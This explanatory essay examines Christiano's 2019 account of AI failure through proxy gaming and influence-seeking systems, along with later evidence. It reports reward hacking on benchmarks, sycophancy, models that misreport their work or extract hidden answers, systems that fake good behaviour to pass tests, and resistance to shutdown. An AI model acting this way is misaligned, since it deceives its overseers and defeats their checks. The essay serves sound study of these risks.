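# The "whimper" and "bang" parts of Paul Christiano's 2019 account of AI failure

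## What did the 2019 account say, and what was it arguing against?

On 17 March 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a short essay on how people could lose control of the future to AI without one system suddenly taking over the world. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, and on its companion research site, the AI Alignment Forum. In Part I, AI systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets slowly displace human judgement. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence of their own have become embedded in the economy and the state, and many of them stop cooperating at about the same time.

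Christiano labelled Part I "going out with a whimper" and Part II "going out with a bang". Both phrases go back to the last line of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". Eliot's line rules the bang out, whereas Christiano kept both endings. (Eliot had second thoughts of his own. In 1958 he said that he would not write those lines again, partly because everyone would now think of the hydrogen bomb, and partly because he was not sure the world would end with either.)

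In 2019 Christiano worked on the safety team at OpenAI, two years after finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour. Asya Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, presented him as one of the relatively hopeful people in the field. He told her that he saw no good evidence for confident pessimism. He also expected more from efforts to inspect the inside of AI systems than did researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a more pessimistic nonprofit. In a comment under his own essay, posted as paulfchristiano, he wrote that people avoid catastrophe in his median outcome, so the essay describes an outcome he thought less likely.

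### The picture he opposed

Christiano thought AI failure would probably not look like what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

The research literature has a more careful version of the stereotype, in which the AI need not be malicious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well while it is weak, to keep its overseers content, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom's readers usually pictured one such system. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Zack M. Davis recalled that followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had long thought about a single AI that improves itself to superintelligence while the world still looks much like today's.

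How plausible that is depends largely on the speed of "takeoff", the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth instead, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with a usual rate of roughly three percent. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

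Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff was more likely to be slow than fast. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A machine slightly less capable than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. On this view, by the time any AI could overpower humanity, people will have handed much of the world's work to weaker AIs. In the 2019 essay, Christiano tries to work out how things go wrong in such a world.

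### The two parts

Both parts start from the way machine learning produces its systems. Engineers choose a training objective, which scores behaviour, instead of writing out the behaviour they want line by line. An automatic procedure then makes many small changes to a policy (the rule that determines what the system does given what it observes) and keeps the changes that raise the score. Christiano therefore described training as a search through an enormous number of possible policies. In a reply to a reader, he summarised much of machine learning as "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". Such a search can go wrong because the score measures the wrong thing, or because a policy scores well in the service of a goal nobody intended.

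In Part I, Christiano argues that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to achieve but will help less with goals that are hard to measure. Trial and error works well when people can measure results easily over short periods. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep whichever ones work. Helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. To apply machine learning to such goals, people will use proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for value to customers or reported crime for actual crime. As AI systems push harder on the proxies, the proxies will become worse measures of what people care about. People may be getting richer all the while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In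 the end, human intentions are one weak force among many.

Part II concerns the policies that training produces. Some of these systems may seek influence, either for its own sake or to serve another goal, and doing the assigned job well is a good way to get it. Christiano used "influence" to mean control in general, with control of the military as a central example, and he later regretted the word because it made readers think of persuasion. Such systems look useful and harmless for as long as that helps them gain influence. It may stop helping once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at once. A shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, then sets off a cascade of failures, and afterwards people face a set of capable systems that they cannot remove. Christiano also allowed for a version without visible destruction, in which leaders one day find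 that the automated institutions under them ignore their orders.

Davis did not understand Part II at first, but came to read it as the classic treacherous turn happening piecemeal across many systems in society, instead of inside one superintelligence. That is a helpful first reading, and it shows that Christiano is closer to Bostrom than the essay's opening suggests. Christiano rejected the idea of a single malicious machine that takes over suddenly, but kept the idea of systems that behave well until they no longer need to.

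Researchers now call the two ways the search can go wrong outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means that the training objective itself rewards the wrong thing. John Maxwell, another commenter, pointed to an AI playing a boat-racing game that collected power-ups instead of completing the race properly, because its reward function failed to capture what the designers wanted. Inner misalignment means that the system ends up with a goal that differs from the training objective, even if the objective was fine. Christiano had used evolution to make this point in 2018. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but he said it would be a mistake to describe a human as aiming to reproduce as much as possible. In the 2019 essay he still used an older phrase, "optimization daemons", for the influence-seeking patterns of Part II. Part I roughly corresponds to outer misalignment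 and Part II to inner misalignment, though Christiano wrote that no clean line separates a proxy that breaks down completely from a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

### The conditions he attached

Christiano presented the two parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". He had defined the term a year earlier, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared this to a human assistant doing their honest best. If the assistant buys apples because they believe the boss likes them, but the boss prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. This is because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. An aligned AI could misread an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. On AXRP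 (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano gave the stock example of a misaligned system, one that wants the far future to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

He admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought "what the operator wants" was even more problematic. But the definition is precise enough to establish what the essay is about. A law-enforcement system that improves its figures by suppressing complaints is misaligned however well it scores, because it is pursuing the figures, which nobody asked it to do. An obedient system that helps a dictator is aligned with the dictator, so it is mostly outside the essay's subject.

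Christiano also assumed that many people and institutions would be using AI widely before the worst happened, and he conceded that this becomes less likely the faster progress goes. With a fast enough takeoff, his expectations moved back towards the caricature he had started from. He thought the basic problems would be much the same even then, but would play out inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. As a forecast, the picture of corporations, police forces and legislatures slowly escaping human control therefore applies to the slow case. The two underlying problems, measurable targets that fail to capture what people care about and influence-seeking systems, are meant to apply whether progress is slow or fast.

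Christiano wrote near the top of the essay that none of its concerns were novel. One later reviewer, writing as niplav, found this unhelpful because Christiano didn't indicate whether he was summarising published work or things that people around him knew. The reviewer particularly wanted a link to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Towards the end, Christiano cautioned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, and he offered the details as illustration.

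### Wei Dai's objection

The comment with the most votes under the essay came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong. Wei Dai argued that AI could go badly in so many separate ways that no single story, however broad, clearly covers most of the probability. He gave five that Christiano had left out or left in the shade:

- AI-driven propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane.
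- Groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AIs, and each builds its own utopia, some of them terrible.
- AIs can merge with one another far more easily than human firms can, so a country lets one AI run its entire economy, and that AI eventually turns on humanity.
- The same pressure to merge leads AIs to fix in place a flawed version of human values.
- The stereotyped catastrophe happens after all, for instance because a great deal of spare computing hardware is lying around when somebody finds the last missing piece.

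In his reply, Christiano divided the list into aggravating factors and separate problems. He saw the all-controlling economic AI and the stereotyped catastrophe as factors that worsen the risks he described and change the details but not the outline. He saw the other three as different problems, not related to intent alignment as such, although aligned AI might help with them. He wanted to show what failure looks like under "business as usual", hoping this would help people distinguish objections to there being any risk at all from objections to an aggravating factor, such as a fast takeoff or a war.

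Wei Dai would have nearly reversed the sorting. He saw merging AIs as a problem separate from intent alignment, and mass propaganda as an extreme case of getting what you measure. He has a point about propaganda, because persuading someone versus helping them find the truth is the first pair on Christiano's list of easy and hard goals, an example Christiano credits to Wei Dai. Where propaganda belongs probably depends on who gets what they asked for. If a government wants a docile public and its AI delivers one, the AI is aligned with the government. If everyone asked for good information and got manipulation instead, the case belongs in Part I.

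His other worry was that readers remember a vivid story and may come away thinking it is the main or only thing to fear from AI, unless the writer stresses that it is one risk among many. The exchange stopped there. Christiano's reply seems sufficient on the question of scope, since he had plainly stated his condition near the top of the essay. But Wei Dai also mentioned that he had missed that condition on his first reading, partly because of a display fault on the site he was using. If such a careful reader could mistake the essay for a general account of AI risk, others were likely to do so too.

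Tobias Baumann made a similar complaint, that the account left out failures of cooperation between AI systems, conflicts that cause large-scale suffering, and radical changes in human values. He also asked why advanced AI should worsen the problems Christiano described, which societies have always had, and wondered whether it might be best to avoid doom stories altogether. Christiano answered that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. He agreed that AI would not necessarily be especially good at pursuing easily measured goals.

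### Standing

LessWrong's editors curated the essay. Oliver Habryka, announcing the decision, said he expected it and its comments to serve as a reference for quite a while. In the site users' review of 2019 posts, Rohin Shah and Davis both nominated it. Shah acknowledged that it had little concrete detail but found Part II a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent. Richard Ngo reread the essay for examples, found the collapse described in Part II too vague to tell him what to expect, and came to think that collapse less likely.

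According to the *2019 Review*, 88 people took part in the vote and evaluated 116 posts, and the 61 voters with the most standing on the site put Christiano's essay first. The editors then included it in *The Engines of Cognition*, a printed collection whose contents they listed in *Book Launch*. These results measure esteem within one community, many of whose members already took AI risk seriously, and are little evidence of whether the forecast is right.

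Researchers still cite the essay. *The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 paper on how much an AI system loses when humans can override it, calls the influence-seeking story the "nearest informal ancestor" of its own argument about training. It credits Christiano with the direction of the effect, in which influence-seeking patterns spread while every measured objective looks healthy, until they have captured oversight. But it says his version doesn't explain why even a correctly specified objective would penalise that capture so little.

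## How do measurable proxies erode human influence in Part I?

Part I starts from the point that trial and error needs quick feedback. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can get that feedback, whether it tries out messages or, as *What failure looks like* also suggests, builds a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and searches it for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Someone who wants to help Bob decide lacks such feedback and has to work out why one choice should turn out better than another.

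Christiano also wrote that it is easier to reduce people's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. The two outcomes in each pair are usually correlated, which is why people are content to measure the easier one.

Christiano argued that machine learning widens the gap because a computer can try far more strategies than any human team, and the extra trials help most with goals where the result of each trial can be scored. This matters even if human reasoning about the future improves, as long as it improves more slowly than the methods it competes with.

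Recent measurements fit this step. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is nearly the distinction Christiano drew, but he predicted that the gap would grow, and one set of results can only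 show that it exists.

### How the proxies come apart

An organisation that wants to benefit from these methods has to give them a measurable goal. In one of Christiano's four cases, corporations serve customers as measured by profit. At first, the best way to raise profit may well be to make things people want, but eventually, he wrote, raising profit mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. In another case, law enforcement drives down complaints and raises the public's reported sense of security, but ends up hiding its failures and coercing citizens.

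In the third case, investors seem to be winning but also lose control. They own shares in these increasingly profitable corporations and try to use the money to change the world, but they end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect.

The fourth case is legislation, which becomes good at seeming to address problems. The easiest way to do that may be to stop people from perceiving them. This failure does more damage than the other three because legislation is how a society would normally deal with predatory companies or a dishonest police force.

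All four are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. The policing case shows how a measure becomes less reliable when it is made a target. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60 percent of them, so the police receive 600 reports. As long as that share holds steady, reports rise and fall with crime and are a good proxy.

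Now the city scores an AI system on how few reports come in. Policy A prevents 10 percent of crimes, which leaves 900 crimes and 540 reports. Policy B prevents no crime but makes reporting so tiresome that victims report only 45 percent of crimes, which gives 450 reports. A system that minimises reports will choose B. To get reports that low by preventing crime, it would have to prevent a quarter of all crimes, and discouraging reports is probably much easier.

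The obvious fix is a victim survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of residents about crimes against them, including those they didn't report to the police. Suppose victims mention 90 percent of crimes to the interviewers, so the city's estimate starts at 900. Policy A lowers the estimate to 810, while policy B leaves it at 900. If the city scores the system on the survey, A beats B. The survey also exposes B, because reports have fallen steeply while the survey estimate hasn't changed.

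But policies are now chosen to lower the survey's estimate. Policy C makes victims wary of interviewers, or persuades them that a stolen bicycle is not worth mentioning, until they mention only 75 percent of crimes. The estimate falls to 750, so C scores better than A.

| Illustrative policy | Crimes | Reports to police | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 600 | 900 |
| A: prevent 10% of crimes | 900 | 540 | 810 |
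| B: discourage reporting | 1,000 | 450 | 900 |
| C: discourage survey answers | 1,000 | 600 | 750 |

The city can patch the measure again by requiring both figures to fall, auditing the interviewers, or counting hospital admissions for assault. Each patch makes cheating harder, and if cheating becomes harder than preventing crime, the proxy works as intended. So measurement can succeed as long as people patch the measure faster than the system finds ways around the patches.

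### When people hand over the patching

Christiano accepted that people will notice the problems and keep ahead of them for a while by improving the proxies and imposing ad hoc restrictions on manipulation and abuse. He worried that the arrangement would become too complex for unaided human reasoning, so that people would have to patch it by trial and error. In the example, the city would bring in a second AI system to detect tampering with the crime figures, and that system would need a score too. It may flag thousands of trivial cases if the city rewards it for finding tampering. If the city instead rewards it for a low rate of tampering, the easiest way to score well is to search less thoroughly.

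Donald Hobson, commenting under *What failure looks like*, was more hopeful about the patching. He imagined an AI that reduces reported crime by making the report form longer, and thought people would quickly realise what it was doing. It would have to fail and be repaired many times before it found a method nobody noticed. Those failures would make the public mistrustful and slow the use of such systems. He didn't expect the result to be much more powerful, or less aligned, than modern capitalism.

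Hobson also gave an example that supports the opposite conclusion. A system that runs traffic lights, with no built-in aversion to crashes, would cause several crashes that were clearly its fault before learning to cause only those that could be blamed on someone else. People can patch only the failures they see, so after enough rounds of patching, the remaining failures are the ones people are bad at seeing.

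In the last step of the mechanism, large attempts at reform meet opposition from the systems they target. In Christiano's version, this opposition can come from systems pursuing their scores, without any resentment of reform. Suppose a reform would reduce a company's profits, and the company's AI can choose advertising, lobbying and legal strategy as well as products. Actions that weaken the reform will then raise profits, and the AI will find them when it searches for profitable actions. Christiano pictured the opposition as the combined effect of millions of optimisers with simple goals. The argument assumes that people have given these systems a wide range of actions, since a system that can only set the timing of traffic lights can't lobby against a reform.

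### Why nobody may be able to say when it went wrong

In Christiano's picture, many ordinary people would have a vague sense that something was wrong. Strong populist movements might push for reform, but they would mostly be poorly directed. A few states might actually slow down, but they would rapidly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

Educated people would have good reasons to disagree about whether things were going well. People really would be getting richer for a while. The AI systems would behave much as companies and officials already do, for example by lobbying against the public interest. Someone could fairly ask whether the systems' purposes were so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

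People would normally settle an argument about whether something has gone wrong by looking at crime figures, company accounts, satisfaction surveys and the news, but these are the things being optimised. Christiano named the appearance of prosperity as one of the easily measured goals, so a country where something has gone wrong could still have excellent statistics. Even if people eventually agree that there is a problem, they may no longer be able to reverse it, a condition that later writers call lock-in.

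### Is any of this new?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked whether Part I described a future AI catastrophe or current events. He thought civilisation had already lost most of its ability to get anything it couldn't measure in a short feedback loop, and that this was quite bad even before machine learning made it much worse. Tobias Baumann also thought these problems were old, but he was more optimistic and thought AI might ease them as well as worsen them.

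The researcher Ben Garfinkel took the historical comparison furthest, arguing that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and optimised them more heavily, while life has been getting better. He and Mowshowitz disagree about whether this trend has been helping or harming us. Christiano can accept much of both views, because he presented machine learning as a force that amplifies existing social dynamics. His argument then depends on how much it amplifies them, and he didn't say how much would be too much.

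Baumann also objected that a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano conceded the point in principle, but added that, in a real sense, getting past the preference for easy goals requires solving alignment. This seems right. An intelligent system could understand that the city wants less crime rather than fewer reports, but training it by rewarding low numbers of reports would not obviously make it act on that understanding.

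Other readers considered whether better measurement could solve the problem. John Maxwell suggested trying many measurements and keeping whichever generalises best. This would help with policies like B, which a second measurement exposes, but somebody would still have to judge which measurement generalised best, and Part I is about what happens when that judgement gets too hard. Jan Kulveit thought human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world, in which case proxies could represent them.

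Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default. He read it as assuming that human reasoning stays about as powerful as it is now, when people could use AI to improve it. Christiano's own research aimed at this kind of improvement. But helping people reason well is itself one of the hard-to-measure goals on Christiano's list. Bob may give the same rating to an assistant that informs him and one that only makes him feel well informed. Shah's solution can work only if someone finds a way to train the first kind early, while people can still tell the two apart.

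*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post from December 2019, made three objections. The first was that people try a new tool on everything and soon notice where it doesn't work. The post illustrated this with a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig used an early computer to design his diet and got 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, he got 200 bouillon cubes a day. In the end he ate a common-sense diet.

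Dantzig could check the diet his program recommended before eating it, however. One reply pointed out that algorithms of that period gave recommendations people could ignore, whereas the systems in Part I act on the world and make subtler mistakes than recommending far too much vinegar. Another reader thought Part I applied only once AI was responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, which has no historical precedent.

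The second objection was that Part I should show up gradually, yet no sign of it was visible at the end of the 2010s despite the wide use of machine learning. Replies cited disputes over whether automated decisions are fair, which is hard to measure, and social media algorithms that pursue clicks by changing what their users want. These are reasonable candidates for early signs, but the 90 percent threshold limits the theory to a future economy, so examples from the present one give it little support.

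Christiano singled out ease of measurement even though machine learning was also weak at causal reasoning and at learning from small amounts of data. He argued that those weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improved. Ease of measurement seems different because it limits what people can reward, and a more capable learner does not change that.

### Would AI agents cost more than human ones?

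The economist Robin Hanson thought economists had already studied Christiano's problem. They call a person who hires help a principal and the helper an agent. An agent can earn extra "agency rents" when the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, as when a builder charges for a full day but leaves at three.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that such losses should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI agents do twice as much for people, people may lose twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead. Economic models of the problem usually assume perfectly rational agents, the cleverest possible, yet typically find modest rents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers. He concluded that anyone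 who expects an apocalypse has to show what makes AI agents so different.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, raised this with Christiano, who said that he did not expect enormous rents. People might well become richer in absolute terms by employing AI, much as he thought Americans gain from a rising China. But AI systems would also gain, and people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth. The serious losses come later, when the systems use what they have accumulated. Agency models do not cover these losses, just as economists would not count it as an agency rent if an agent saved her wages, bought a gun and shot her employer.

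Carlier and Davidson found the literature consistent with Christiano's account but not very informative about it. Despite a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also warned that the models are brittle, so a result about one kind of contract may not carry over to another. Hanson replied that critics can say this about any body of theory. He has a point about the burden of argument, but because the literature almost never considers principals who are less rational than their agents, it is weak evidence that such principals are safe.

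The size of the rents still matters because, on this account, rents are how AI systems get rich. Complex and opaque tasks tend to raise rents, while competition tends to lower them, which could be important if anyone can copy an AI cheaply. When Wei Dai questioned why competition wouldn't eliminate the rents, Carlier and Davidson softened their claim from saying that AI agents *will* get some rents to saying that they *could*.

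Christiano's answer deals with Hanson's objection, but it changes how Part I reads. Extortion and theft by corporations do not sound like a world in which people are better off, and Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable given the original wording. If the loss is of relative influence, the two centuries of rising living standards that Garfinkel cites are no longer evidence against Christiano's claim. But the claim also becomes much harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of humanity's share of influence over its future.

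### Evidence that AI systems optimise how results look

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

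OpenAI's measurements did not show a problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

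That episode matches Part I on a small scale, up to the point where someone notices. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on the 28th. It promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to block future releases based on human judgement even when the metrics look good, which goes against the trend Christiano described.

"Reward hacking" means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to reflect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The AI agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, and the measure of hacking was the gap between the two pass rates. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that take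 fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that take more than 25,000. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Some of this gap must come from ordinary bad programming, since features that work alone often fail together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains a good part of it. Whatever the cause, a developer who relies on the visible tests will see them pass even though the software doesn't work.

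In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the cheating by giving seven AI agents prediction problems that contained an optional shortcut. In one problem, records from the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up each source's earlier values instead of learning the underlying pattern. The shortcut raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources. Across all the problems, judges classed 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking.

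In half of those runs, the agents had instructions to improve the public score and no warning about shortcuts, so they were arguably doing as they were told. The cheating rate was 60.2 percent in these runs and 54.0 percent in the other half, where the agents were explicitly warned. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often after the warning. Agents frequently named the shortcut or questioned their own method while cheating, so ignorance does little to explain their behavior.

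Cheating can distort measurements of AI itself. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Benchmark scores can mislead even without cheating, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observed in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The leading models averaged 65 percent of the marks on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group.

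Epoch AI also tested models on research, where the final product is a written account that a person has to believe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. When they adjusted for running time, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable's gave no improvement.

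The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, they had to check everything by hand.

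*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This suggests that patches may be working, but it does little to settle the argument over Part I, because Christiano also expected patches to work at first.

The evidence supports the early steps of Part I, in which AI systems optimize a proxy until it no longer matches what people wanted, but it falls far short of showing a society losing control. In every case people found the problem, usually because they had a hidden test, a known right answer or time to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could withdraw its model within days. None of the cases shows AI systems defeating a reform, or an institution that could no longer tell good results from bad. The experiments also don't show whether a model that learns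 to cheat on tests goes on to misbehave more widely.

People have begun to hand some of the checking to AI, though. Prasad and colleagues used two AI models to judge which runs involved cheating, and both came from model families that were also being tested. They checked for favouritism and found no significant effect. They also validated the judges against human annotations, which was possible because people could still read the runs and decide for themselves.

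## How do influence-seeking systems cause a sudden collapse in Part II?

The systems in Part I do harm by pursuing the scores people set as their goals. In Part II, some systems have aims nobody gave them, and they score well because a good score helps them gain influence. People may see no difference between such a system and a good one for years, until behaving well no longer helps it gain influence.

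### How training could produce influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compared influence-seeking systems to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Things that try to expand their own influence tend to gain more of it, unless competition or a deliberate effort holds them back. Once some of the policies tried in training understand the world in detail, a policy that seeks influence will score well too, because people give more work, money and authority to systems that perform well.

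Erich Grunewald, who read the essay in 2023, thought this sounded circular. Training favours behaviour for its effect on the score, so he couldn't see why it should matter that a good score also brings influence. Christiano asked him to imagine a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. The policy could work out that it needs a low loss (the measure of error that training reduces) to get them. If it then achieves a low loss, training may keep it for that reason, without having to favour paperclips or influence.

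This answers the objection that the argument is circular, but it shows only that such a policy could persist through training. A policy whose goal is simply to do the job would get an equally low loss, so the argument gives no reason to think training is more likely to produce the paperclip policy.

John Maxwell raised a different doubt, citing the boat-racing AI that collected power-ups instead of finishing the race properly. If the AI had wanted power-ups for ever, he argued, it should have finished the race so that its supervisors wouldn't switch it off. Christiano replied that he was worried mostly about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, rather than about designers specifying a goal for which influence happens to be useful. Another commenter, TurnTrout, wondered whether this could happen even if the objective penalised gaining influence. It could, because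 a system's own goal may differ from the objective, and an influence-seeking system would have good reason to avoid the penalty during training.

Ajeya Cotra later called this behaviour "playing the training game". Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes an imaginary model called Alex, which understands that it is a machine-learning system and knows how people train it. While humans are in control, Alex can earn the most reward by playing this game. It deliberately appears safe at all times, and manipulates people in some of the cases where their errors of judgement mean that manipulation is rewarded.

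Christiano didn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies, and he gave one reason for fear and one for reassurance. The reason for fear is that influence helps with a wide range of goals, such as making paperclips, earning money or surviving, whereas the goal the designers intended is a narrow target.

It is reassuring that training makes small changes to policies that already work, rather than picking policies at random. Suppose a company trains an AI to answer customers' complaints. An early version is too simple to reason about its own training, so it can raise its score only by giving better answers. By the time a later version could pretend to be helpful, it may already be trying to help customers.

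Christiano saw a weakness in this reassurance because, if the later version still slightly misunderstands its goal, training can raise the score either by improving that understanding or by making the system a little more interested in influence. He considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people made a concerted effort to prevent it.

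Jan Kulveit was somewhat more hopeful. A policy that seeks influence may need more computation than a straightforward one, presumably because it has to plan for its own goal as well as do the job. Designers could therefore discourage it by penalizing computation. He suspected that something similar helps keep human minds stable, but did not know whether it would work for much more capable systems.

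The number of goals that lead to influence-seeking is only weak evidence that training will produce influence-seeking systems, because training may reach some policies far more easily than others. The argument depends more on whether systems learn the intended goal before they can fake having it, which is a question to test by experiment.

### Why the systems would be hard to root out

People could respond by giving more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, but then seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. A careless test can make matters worse, because an influence-seeking system will work hard to pass it and an honest one may not.

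Christiano called attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and argued that they depend on an epistemic advantage, meaning that the suppressor must understand the situation better than the system under suspicion. A bank's auditor can catch a dishonest clerk if she knows how the records work and the clerk doesn't know which ones she will check. If the clerk understands the records better than she does, he may only learn from the audit what to hide. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, people will need other AI systems to do the auditing. Those systems will also come from training, so some of them may seek influence too.

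The lack of an epistemic advantage is already a practical concern. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether the models have simply learned in training to do well on them.

As a precaution, Christiano suggested not training a large system end to end on a single final score. If engineers build it from parts they understand, they are more likely to notice what kind of reasoning emerges. This would help prevent influence-seeking but do less to remove it, because a complicated economy of interacting systems offers many ways to gain influence. He thought influence-seeking could even arise across a network of automated companies, without existing in any one computer.

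### From useful service to collapse

Early on, influence-seeking systems may provide services that earn money for themselves and their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. People benefit from this, which makes it hard to object.

Christiano imagined that systems would occasionally fail badly. An automated corporation might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and defending itself when people tried to decommission it. People would probably have a general understanding of the danger, but they would not know how large it was, and reducing it might be expensive. Governments may therefore wait for a warning shot, a failure small enough to survive and clear enough to prompt a response.

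That warning may never come if people are good at stopping small failures. Suppose that whenever an automated company steals, auditors catch it before the losses reach a million dollars. No government then sees a reason to pay for an overhaul. Meanwhile, the auditors have removed the systems that stole too early and left any that are waiting for a better opportunity, so a low rate of small failures is poor evidence that a large one is unlikely.

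Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems stop working as intended at about the same time. Before that point, people can switch off the failing systems and go back to older methods, so a system that misbehaves loses its influence. Afterwards, too few people may remember how to run the power grid or distribute food without AI. Influence-seeking systems then have a reason to prioritize what they will control after a catastrophe over keeping their place in the existing order.

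Christiano expected the catastrophe to begin during a period of unusual vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Recovery would become impossible in such an emergency sooner than in normal conditions, and the emergency would also cause the first shocks. A few automated systems would fail in response to a local shock and make it worse. Other systems would then face conditions unlike those in their training and start to fail too. People would worsen the disruption as they panicked and lost their usual incentives to do their jobs.

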